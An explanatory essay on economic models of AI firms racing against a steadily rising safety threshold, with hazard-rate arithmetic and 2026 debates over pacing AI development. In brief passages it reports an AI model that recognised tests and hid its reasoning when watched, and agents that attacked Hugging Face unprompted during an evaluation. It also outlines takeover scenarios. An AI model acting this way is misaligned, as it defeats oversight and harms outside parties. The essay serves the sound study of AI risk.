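# Can AI safety keep pace with AI capabilities? Models with a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate

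## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world. Other people, many of them at the same companies, work on AI safety. They try to make these systems do what their makers intend, find out when they do not, and limit the harm. Safety work may not advance as fast as capabilities. Suppose that capabilities advance by ten units a year on some scale, and that safety work makes another six units of capability safe to use each year. If both start at the same level, then after one year the most capable systems are four units beyond what anyone can run safely, and after three years they are twelve units beyond it. If danger grows with this gap, companies could limit it by advancing capabilities at six units a year instead of ten. But each company sets its own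 speed, and one that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this situation mathematically. Two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate that neither can change. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. To follow the answer, readers need one idea from statistics, the hazard rate, and two from economics, equilibrium and the distinction between exogenous and endogenous quantities.

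### What counts as progress

Capability progress is growth in what a system can do, such as writing working software, finding security holes, solving research problems and working for longer without help. Companies track it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. After Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, it claimed first place on a coding index run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Such scores do not combine into a single scale, and the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* (2026) that nobody can measure the frontier. A model that gives each company a single capability number therefore simplifies a lot.

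Safety progress is even harder to measure on a single scale because it covers activities with little in common. Alignment is the work of giving a system aims and habits that match human intentions. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model. Testing means giving a system tasks to see whether it can do something dangerous, or is inclined to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants more time for all three and for what he calls "operational excellence", as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026). Institutional readiness means having the laws, inspectors and emergency procedures that a dangerous system would call for. Fudenberg and Koh let their threshold represent either alignment research or institutional preparedness, though the two may advance at different speeds. A research result can spread in days,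 while Amodei concedes that passing laws can take time.

Safety methods can also become less effective. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, describes one case in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). Outside testers found that Astra, an OpenAI model, could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model recognises the test. A steadily rising threshold leaves out such setbacks.

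### Hazard rates

In the models, catastrophe is a single, irreversible event that can happen at any moment. The hazard rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability that catastrophe has happened by the end of the period is 1 − e^(−H), where e is about 2.718.

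If the hazard rate is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability that the event happens during the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is less than 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if the event hasn't already happened. Treating the hazard as a 1 percent chance each month gives nearly the same figure, 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11.4 percent. The exponential formula is the limit of this calculation as the time steps approach zero.

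| Hazard rate per month | Duration | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 year | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.01 for six months, then 0.03 | 1 year | 0.24 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 5 years | 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 10 years | 1.20 | 70% |
| 0.10 | 1 year | 1.20 | 70% |

H can also be calculated from the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is 75 percent, the chance of survival is e^(−H) = 1/4, so H = ln 4, or about 1.39. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a month, H would take about eleven and a half years to reach that level. Halving the hazard rate throughout would halve H to 0.69, but would reduce the probability of catastrophe by only a third, to 50 percent. If the hazard rate stays above some positive level forever, catastrophe is certain eventually, because H grows without limit. Even at 0.001 a month, the probability reaches 50 percent after about 58 years. It therefore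 matters a great deal whether safety work eventually catches up and brings the rate to zero, or only keeps it small.

### Exogenous, endogenous, equilibrium

Two drivers are taking delivery vans along a snowy mountain road behind a plough, each hoping to reach the town first. They can stay behind the plough or pass it onto the uncleared road, where a van may skid at any moment and block the way for both. The plough's speed is exogenous, meaning that it is set from outside the situation and nothing the drivers do changes it. The vans' speeds are endogenous because the drivers choose them, each taking the other's choice into account. If the drivers could together pay for a second plough, the speed of clearing would become endogenous too.

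Fudenberg and Koh assume that the pace of safety is exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside, and that it is constant. Either assumption could be false while the other holds. For example, a thaw might speed up the plough, so that its speed was no longer constant, but the drivers would still have no effect on it.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. Suppose two drivers each earn 10 if both stay behind the plough, while a driver who pulls ahead alone earns 12, or nothing after a crash. If the chance of a crash is one in twelve, pulling ahead earns 11 on average, which is more than 10, so both staying behind is not an equilibrium. If the chance is one in three, pulling ahead earns only 8 on average, so both staying behind is an equilibrium, and no police are needed to enforce it.

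But racing may also be an equilibrium on that same dangerous stretch. If the other van is already in front, the road may be blocked whether or not this driver races, and holding back would only lose trade. Two equilibria can therefore exist, one much better for everyone than the other, because an equilibrium is an outcome that would last, whether or not it is good. Which one the drivers end up in depends on what each expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh find a middle range in their model where both equilibria exist.

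Rodriguez explains that in the AI version, rivals can use every week that a company holds back to release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. So no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that a slowdown would be safer.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The question is urgent largely because AI is being used to build AI. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for the point at which a system can design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the field had not reached this point but might do so sooner than most institutions are ready for. If it does, capabilities will advance faster, and whether safety will too is an open question.

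In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They see "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and they note that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow automated AI research if necessary, but they do not ask for a slowdown. Some signatories went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks may not keep up with development. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.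 Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention "has time to keep up". First, he argued, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and if left unchecked it could advance beyond human understanding and control. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) had attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take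 over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked machines. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) lists similar intrusions by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, all disclosed between July and September.

Outlook India, in *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026), summed up the essay as saying that safety work is falling behind and the gap is widening. In his central sentence, Amodei wrote only about what *could* happen if nobody intervenes. He was definite that an extra year or two spent on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones available then. If he is right, safety progress depends partly on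 how capable the available models are, so treating its speed as fixed from outside leaves out part of what determines it.

Dario Amodei's plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too (quoted in *Pacing the frontier*, Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but neither the plan nor these replies bound anyone to a particular speed of development.

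President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, also disagreed with the proposal. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who expect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

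In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejects the idea that developing AI means throwing "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. A hazard rate fits this view as long as the rate depends on what companies do. Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to slow down enough to get through the present period safely.

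*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) sets out the five principles he proposes for legislation. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The fourth principle is the speed limit on automated AI research. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself that exempts safety work.

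Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow at most four rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 60-day wait six; Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. But the rule doesn't limit the gain in each round, and a company could keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. So the rule slows one feedback loop but doesn't tie capabilities to the state of safety. The fifth principle does, because it would block the training or deployment of models whose added capability comes without matching gains in safety and security. That is much closer to what Fudenberg and Koh mean by pacing, and it requires somebody to judge when the gains match.

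Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) adds that no safety incident prompted the delay. Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI and nothing on aligning the regulators who would be in control. Mowshowitz supported much of the plan but doubted that its tests and audits would have any real force. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the plan does not go far enough. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many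 years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal.

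## The safety threshold and the distance above it

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much extra time safety work needs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the length of the pause needed to make development safe again depends on how far capabilities already exceed the safe level and how fast that level rises.

### How the distance grows and shrinks

Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Fudenberg and Koh call speed 1 racing, and speed 0 is a pause. A firm's capability is its starting level plus its speed added up over time. If time is measured in months, a firm that races for six months gains six units of capability. A firm that pauses keeps the capability it already has. The capability frontier, A, is the capability of the leading firm.

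The safety threshold, X, is the highest capability level that firms can run with no risk of catastrophe, given current safety knowledge and institutions. It starts at X₀ and rises at a constant safety speed, g, so that after t months

X = X₀ + gt, where 0 < g < 1.

The distance above safety is D = A − X. It is positive when the leading firm is above the threshold and negative when it is below. If the leader develops at speed a, D changes at the rate a − g. D therefore grows by 1 − g a month while the leader races and shrinks by g a month during a pause. When a = g, D is constant, and a firm that starts on the threshold and develops at this speed is pacing.

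If a race starts with capabilities at the threshold and lasts t months, it leaves them D = (1 − g)t above it. A pause of D/g months closes that distance. With g = 0.6, the report's opening ratio of six units to ten, a year of racing leaves capabilities 4.8 units above the threshold, and the pause takes 4.8/0.6 = 8 months.

| Safety speed g | D after a year of racing | Pause that closes it |
|---|---|---|
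| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 months |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 48 months |

At g = 0.6, a firm that races for twelve months and then pauses for eight ends at 12 units, the same level as a firm that paces from the start (20 × 0.6 = 12). So racing brings no lasting gain in capability if the firm later waits for safety to catch up. The racing firm gets the capability earlier, along with any profit that brings, but spends the twenty months above the threshold. The pause counts as exposure too, because the danger depends on where the frontier is, not on whether it is moving.

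A pause by the leader alone may not be enough. Suppose D is 4.8, g is 0.6 a month, and a rival three units behind keeps racing. After three months D has fallen to 3, but the rival has caught up. If the rival keeps going, it becomes the frontier and D grows again by 0.4 a month, whatever the paused firm does.

### What a safety speed below 1 assumes

Because g is assumed to lie between 0 and 1, whether safety keeps up depends on the firms' choices. If g were 1 or more, firms that started at or below the threshold could race forever without passing it. If g were 0, waiting would never help, and only firms that stopped at the threshold for good would be safe. Between these values, safety can keep up with firms that hold back but not with firms at full speed.

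The model is somewhat optimistic because X rises without limit. Every level of capability therefore becomes safe eventually, on a date that anyone who knows g can calculate in advance. At g = 0.6, systems 30 units above today's threshold become safe in 50 months. People who think some kinds of system will never be safe to run would have to reject the model at this point, before considering the firms.

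Because g is a fraction of the fastest possible capability growth, it can fall even if safety work doesn't slow down. If automated research doubled the top speed and safety work continued at the same pace, g would drop from 0.6 to 0.3. In the old units, racing would raise D by 1.4 a month instead of 0.4. When the top speed rises, g stays constant only if safety work speeds up by the same factor.

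### Carlsmith's safety range

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) had described much the same picture informally in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. He defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely, and the aim is to keep the frontier inside that range. "Power" here includes both what a system is able to do and what it has the permission and means to do, so connecting an existing model to new tools can also move the frontier.

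Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave partly covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight to find it with. The lamp stands for safety progress, which extends the range through better control of what AI systems aim at, limits on what they could do if they went wrong, and a more resilient outside world. The flashlight stands for risk evaluation, which tells developers where the edge of the range is. The explorers also need the patience to melt the slime before walking on. Carlsmith calls this capability restraint, and it holds back the frontier that human and AI research push forward.

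AI can also do safety research. *AI for AI safety*, by Carlsmith, describes one feedback loop in which better AI speeds up capabilities and another in which AI that is safe to use helps extend the safety range. In his account, the range therefore depends on what developers do with their systems. He notes that relying heavily on restraint would also slow the safety loop, because developers would lack the stronger AI that could have helped. Restraint does not slow safety progress in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because X rises at g whatever the firms do.

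He also gives each developer its own safety range. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms share one threshold, which fits published research and national laws better than how carefully a company runs its own systems. Suppose a careful firm is at 11 and could safely go to 12, while a careless rival is at 9 but can safely handle only 8. The rival is dangerous even though it is behind, and a measure based only on the frontier would miss this because the careful firm is the one at the frontier.

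The standard of safety differs too. Carlsmith allows any fixed standard, such as a given probability of failure, and a stricter standard gives a lower range. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold is the level below which the risk is exactly zero. If no powerful system ever meets that standard, D is positive from the start, and pacing at speed g only keeps the danger from growing.

### Cases that strain a steadily rising threshold

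Difficult cases mostly leave the definition of X standing, but they make it hard to believe that X rises at a constant speed. One difficulty is that AI could cause catastrophe in several ways. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They list five dangers:

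- misaligned AGI takes over
- people use an obedient AGI to dominate others
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI
- many smaller disruptions add up to a collapse
- people gradually hand power to AI until they cannot take it back

They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions and can arise at different stages, some of them long after the first AGI.

If each danger has its own threshold, the level that is safe in every respect is the lowest of them. Suppose the misuse threshold is at 10 and rises at 0.7 a month, and the takeover threshold is at 14 and rises at 0.4 a month. For the first thirteen months misuse sets the limit and X rises at 0.7. After that takeover sets it and X rises at 0.4. The lowest of several steadily rising lines can slow down but never speed up, because the slowest line ends up at the bottom. Anyone who measured g today and projected it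 forward would therefore be too optimistic. Alignment research might not affect some thresholds at all. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is most plausible where countries cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others, and a better-behaved AGI does not make such a promise credible.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that institutions may also lag behind technical safeguards. Laws tend to raise the threshold in steps. If a new law raises it by 7.2 units each year, X rises by 0.6 a month on average but stays flat between laws. Firms that advanced by 0.6 a month would be above X for almost all of each year, by up to 7.2 units just before each law took effect. Using the lowest threshold can also be too pessimistic here, because one safeguard sometimes makes up for another. The paper gives the example of restricted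 access, which leaves less for monitoring to catch.

When a method stops working on newer models, this often shows that X was lower than people thought, not that it has fallen. If a test works on models up to level 10 and fails at level 12, and nothing else makes level 12 safe, then the limit was 10 all along. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers often find it hard to tell whether results on weaker systems will hold for stronger ones, so people are likely to overestimate X in this way. X can also fall, for example if a government repeals a law or attackers find a way around a safeguard that had worked. New training methods might also produce models that are no more capable than the old ones but write down less of their reasoning, as Astra did when told that someone was reading. If X fell by three units, firms that had paced perfectly would be three units above it, and at g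 = 0.6 they would need to pause for five months to return to safety.

The threshold could also stall. For systems that could not overpower humanity even if they tried, developers can prevent much of the danger by limiting what the systems can do. Carlsmith expects that this will not be enough for superintelligent agents, although he does not think it obvious. People would then depend on such agents not wanting to take over, and developers would need much better control of the agents' aims. If researchers needed two years to learn how to do that, X would stay flat for two years, and any development beyond it would be unsafe. Firms that kept pacing at 0.6 through the stall would end up 14.4 units too high and would need a two-year pause once X began to rise again. Each month of pacing through a stall adds a month to the pause afterwards. If researchers never learned how to control the agents'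 aims well enough, the pause would never end.

### Units and probabilities

Subtracting safety from capability seems to combine two quantities that have no common unit. Sienicki and Sienicki write down a similar difference, AI capability minus society's capacity to control it, but warn against reading it as a number. Putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't make them comparable, and the choice of scale affects both the size of the gap and how fast it appears to grow. Suppose a model scores 80 on a benchmark and its safeguards stop 60 percent of test attacks. The difference is 20. On a harder benchmark where the same model scores 50, the difference is −10, although neither the model nor its safeguards have changed.

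X avoids this problem because it is a level of capability, the highest one that is safe, rather than a quantity of safety work. A bridge's load limit is in tonnes, like the weight of a lorry, so the two can be compared without expressing the quality of the steel in tonnes. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for something similar when they say that a meaningful subtraction would express capability through the demands it makes on particular safeguards. They do not calibrate such a scale, and they think a practical assessment would usually keep separate requirements for separate kinds of failure, because an overall score can hide one weak safeguard behind several strong ones.

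Measuring the size of D still requires a unit of capability, though we can tell whether D is positive just by ranking systems by capability and knowing which are safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm can go faster than speed 1, so a unit of capability is what a firm gains in a month of racing at that speed. A distance of 4.8 then means that the leading system is 4.8 months of full-speed work beyond what anyone can run safely. This unit works as long as full speed stays the same. If automation doubles what a firm gains in a month of racing, a distance from last year is no longer directly comparable with one from this year.

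Systems can't even be ranked clearly when one is better at biology and another at hacking. Carlsmith instead proposes a space with many dimensions, containing unsafe regions that developers must stay out of. This is probably closer to the truth, but safety no longer advances at a single speed in such a space.

Sienicki and Sienicki also object that a widening gap does not show that control is inadequate, and that neither the size of the gap nor its growth is a probability of catastrophe. The definition of D supports this. Firms that start six units below the threshold and race for a year at g = 0.6 are still safe at the end, although D has risen by 4.8, from −6 to −1.2. Firms that stay five units above the threshold are in danger every month, even though D is constant. So evidence that capabilities are growing faster than safety does not by itself show that anyone is in danger yet, and evidence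 that the two are growing at the same speed is not reassuring if D is already large.

Fudenberg and Koh use a separate function to convert D into a hazard rate, rather than treating D itself as a probability. This answers the objection within the model, but the choice of function then has to be justified. Sienicki and Sienicki would want an account of how the failure happens, which a formula with D as its only input does not provide.

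### If nobody can observe the threshold

Everyone in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see X, even in a version where each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a time. In practice, developers infer what is safe from tests. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that benchmarks cover particular tasks and conditions and may leave out the tools, users and permissions that matter in real use.

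Mistakes about X do not correct themselves. If firms believe the threshold is two units higher than it is and keep pace with that mistaken threshold, D stays at 2 forever, so the hazard rate never returns to zero and catastrophe is certain eventually. A mistake about g is worse because D keeps growing. If firms advance at 0.6 a month when the true safety speed is 0.5, D rises by 0.1 a month, or six units over five years, which would take a year-long pause to reverse. The model has no smaller accidents to warn firms, although real developers might have some.

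Caution has a downside too, which is delay. Suppose g = 0.6 and firms know only that X is between 8 and 14. If they insist on safety, they must stay at 8, and if X is actually 14, they will reach 14 ten months later than they could have. Better measurement could save those ten months even if safety research went no faster.

A pacing rule that works at one speed of safety research can backfire at another. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several such rules, each of which uses up a one-year lead, in a model where full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. When the computing power for safety research is cut to a fifth, a ceiling on risk raises that probability by 23.9 points, to about 99 percent, while a minimum level of safety work lowers it by 27.7 points. When safety research is weak, developers have to go more slowly to stay under the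 ceiling, so they spend longer in danger. For example, a hazard rate of 0.02 a month adds up to 0.24 over one year, while a rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.36 over three years. Regulators who set a risk ceiling without knowing how productive safety research is could therefore increase the total risk.

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), by Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, uses a different model to study regulation under uncertainty. A technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody knows which. At each date, a firm decides how far to scale it up, and it cannot scale it back. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, since some side effects appear only after time has passed. New information can also change how they interpret earlier observations. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more eager to expand, because it bears less of the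 harm or takes more of the gain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator should cap the scale of the technology at each date and adjust the cap as information comes in. The firm pays nothing below the cap and a prohibitive penalty above it. The cap should follow the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. No other rule guarantees a better worst-case result, whatever the firm knows and however skewed its interests are.

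If a firm knows no more than the regulator, no rule can do better than the regulator steering the technology directly. This sets an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee, and the cap reaches that limit. A firm that knows more stays below the cap because something it has learned, or expects to learn, makes waiting worthwhile. If it is keener than society to expand, it would wait only if waiting was also good for society. A second theorem shows that, for technologies with a finite number of possible levels, this cap is the only rule of its kind that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later, so it works even if the regulator cannot commit itself in advance.

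A regulator can set the cap using its current beliefs and some idea of what it will learn by waiting, without knowing X precisely. But the model has no threshold between safe and unsafe levels, because a harmful technology does more damage at every larger scale, starting from zero. The model also has only one firm, so it doesn't show how a cap would work on rivals in different countries. It doesn't give a number for the speed limit either.

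Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that people can make a harmful technology harmless over time, at a rate that stays the same or falls as the technology's scale grows. The cap remains the best rule. If the rate falls with scale, racing takes the technology further and slows the work of making it safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, X rises at the same rate however far ahead the frontier is. Amodei's proposed wait between models could also respond to new information, but it limits how often a company may advance, while Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap limits how far it may have advanced by a given date.

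## From distance to danger: the hazard function

Fudenberg and Koh convert the distance above safety, D, into a hazard rate with this function:

λ(D) = 0 when D ≤ 0, and λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) when D > 0.

The hazard rate λ is zero at or below the threshold. Above it, λ = λ₀ + φ(D), where λ₀ is zero or positive and D is the distance above the threshold. The function φ starts at zero and never falls. It is also concave, so each extra unit of distance adds no more danger than the one before. Two simple cases are a constant hazard, where every positive distance is equally dangerous, and a linear hazard, where λ = κD. In the linear case, doubling the distance doubles the danger, and κ is the hazard rate one unit above the threshold.

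### Racing, then pausing

Suppose the hazard is linear and two firms start level on the threshold. They race for T years and then pause until safety catches up. With time in years, a unit of capability is a year of full-speed work. D rises to (1 − g)T during the race and the pause takes (1 − g)T/g years, so the firms spend T/g years above the threshold in all. The hazard rate climbs in a straight line to κ(1 − g)T and then falls in a straight line to zero. Its graph is a triangle, and the cumulative hazard is the triangle's area:

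H = ½ × (T/g) × κ(1 − g)T = κ(1 − g)T²/(2g).

For a two-year race with κ = 0.05, the results are:

| Safety speed g | Greatest distance | Length of pause | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 8 months | 0.033 | 3.3% |
| 1/2 | 1.0 | 2 years | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 1/4 | 1.5 | 6 years | 0.30 | 26% |
| 1/10 | 1.8 | 18 years | 0.90 | 59% |

Halving the safety speed from 1/2 to 1/4 triples the cumulative hazard, because the firms climb higher above the threshold and it then takes much longer to catch up with them. Most of the danger can come after the firms stop racing. At g = 1/4, the two years of racing add 0.075 to H, and the six-year pause adds the other 0.225.

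The length of the race matters even more, since H grows with the square of the length. At g = 1/2, a four-year race followed by a pause has a cumulative hazard of 0.4, or a 33 percent chance of catastrophe. Firms that split it into two two-year races, each followed by a full pause, reach the same capability on the same date with a cumulative hazard of 0.2, or an 18 percent chance. So firms that cannot follow the threshold exactly should at least keep each race short. If the hazard were constant above the threshold, splitting the race wouldn't help, because the firms would spend just as long above it either way.

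If the firms never pause, the cumulative hazard H after t years is κ(1 − g)t²/2. With κ = 0.05 and g = 1/2, the probability of catastrophe passes 50 percent after about seven and a half years and 99 percent after about nineteen. Raising the safety speed g to 0.99 delays the 50 percent point to about 53 years. Endless racing makes catastrophe certain under every hazard function that Fudenberg and Koh allow, provided there is any danger above the threshold. Because φ never decreases, the hazard rate never falls while the firms race, so H grows without limit. Firms may still choose to race, since they earn profits until the disaster and value early profits more than late ones.

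### What the function takes for granted

Few regulators of dangerous technologies ask for zero risk. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American standard for nuclear reactors that allows a core-damage rate of up to one in 10,000 per year. If AI systems just below the threshold carried that much risk, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be about 1 percent. Treating this risk as zero makes little difference to a firm that plans a few decades ahead, but it matters a lot to anyone who cares about the very long run, because even a small hazard adds up.

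Another reason to expect some risk below the threshold is that companies may not use the safety methods they have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the oversight a company is capable of from the oversight it achieves, since cost or negligence can lead it to do less than it could. Oversight here means understanding the research process and exercising control over it. Defining X by the precautions companies actually take would make the risk below it zero again, but X would no longer be exogenous, because it would depend partly on the companies' own care.

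The hazard may jump by λ₀ as soon as a system crosses the safety threshold, because some safeguards work completely until a system can defeat them. A locked room, for example, holds everyone who can't pick the lock. Where safeguards weaken gradually, we can set λ₀ to zero. The jump matters most for small mistakes. Suppose firms pace 0.01 units too high for a decade. With a linear hazard and κ = 0.05, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 percent. With a jump of λ₀ = 0.02 a year, it is about 18 percent, so the firms would need to know almost exactly where the threshold is.

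Concavity is harder to defend. A system slightly beyond what people can control might occasionally fool a tester, while one far beyond it might copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, places three quarters of the hazard in the last three months of a full-speed takeoff. Takeoff here means the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. This steep rise comes from how the model is calibrated, and nobody has measured it. But the curve has to flatten somewhere, because once a system could overcome any defence, more capability adds little danger. A plausible curve might therefore steepen at first and flatten later, so that only its upper part would be concave.

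Fudenberg and Koh assume that the hazard function is concave, so doubling the length of a race that ends in a full pause multiplies H by at least two and at most four. If the hazard grew with the square of the distance, doubling the race would multiply H by eight. A concave function can therefore understate the danger of long races. Fudenberg and Koh also rely on concavity to show that faster safety progress makes firms more willing to pace.

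They further assume that a catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on the firms. They point out that firms that also cared about harm to others would be easier to keep at a safe pace, so the model is pessimistic in this respect. It is optimistic about disasters that leave the firms in business. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the danger that people use an obedient AGI to dominate others. The company that owned the AGI might do very well, in which case it would have no financial reason to avoid the danger. An accident that ruined only the leader would also change the incentives, because its rival would gain customers.

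Finally, the hazard depends only on the leading firm's capability, so two firms at the frontier are no more dangerous than one. This assumption makes sense if both would make the same mistakes, or if the danger comes from knowledge that spreads to everyone. But two firms running separate systems have two chances to lose control of one. If each frontier firm added its own hazard, the chance of catastrophe in the two-year race at g = 1/2 would be 18 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

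### State risk and step risk

Fudenberg and Koh's model includes only state risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the danger of being in a certain situation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguished it from step risk, the danger of moving to a new one. The danger from asteroids is a state risk, because it adds up for as long as people live on an unprotected planet. Training a new AI system with unknown properties is a step risk. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan compares the two kinds of risk to the dangers of a mountain expedition, where climbers face some danger for each day they spend at high altitude and some for each stretch they climb.

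Suppose a developer wants to gain twelve units of capability and safety work makes no progress. Running the systems carries a state hazard of 0.02 a month, and each unit gained carries a step hazard of 0.02. At one unit a month, state risk and step risk each add 0.24 to the cumulative hazard, and the probability of catastrophe is 38 percent. At half that speed, the project takes 24 months, so state risk rises to 0.48. Step risk stays at 0.24 because there are still twelve units to gain, and the probability of catastrophe rises to 51 percent. The case for slowing down therefore depends on what safety work achieves in the extra months.

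Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) extend this reasoning in *Existential Risk and Growth*. In their basic model, the hazard rate depends only on society's level of technology and is always positive. If technology stopped advancing, the hazard rate would stay where it is forever, so a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually. If higher levels of technology are eventually safe enough, people should get through the dangerous levels quickly. Speeding up can't raise the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, and may lower it.

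This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms return to safety by stopping. The models differ in what happens during the stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's index of technology includes protective technologies such as vaccines, so protection stops improving when technology does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, X keeps rising at speed g while the firms are stopped.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which protection improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of technology. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls as 1/(1 + t)² as protection improves. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. So when developers can't change the pace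 of safety, speeding up capabilities can make a possible catastrophe certain, even with a hazard function very different from Fudenberg and Koh's.

Step risk is independent of speed only if each advance is equally dangerous however quickly it follows the last one. In slides for a 2025 talk, also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard from new technology grow in proportion to speed^ζ. When ζ = 1, speed has no direct effect on the cumulative hazard. When ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous if they are run at the same time than if they are run one after another. Halving the speed halves the cumulative hazard if ζ = 2, but raises it by 41 percent if ζ = 1/2. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI if a slower developer has time to study one model before training the next. Slowing down would then reduce step risk even if safety research went no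 faster.

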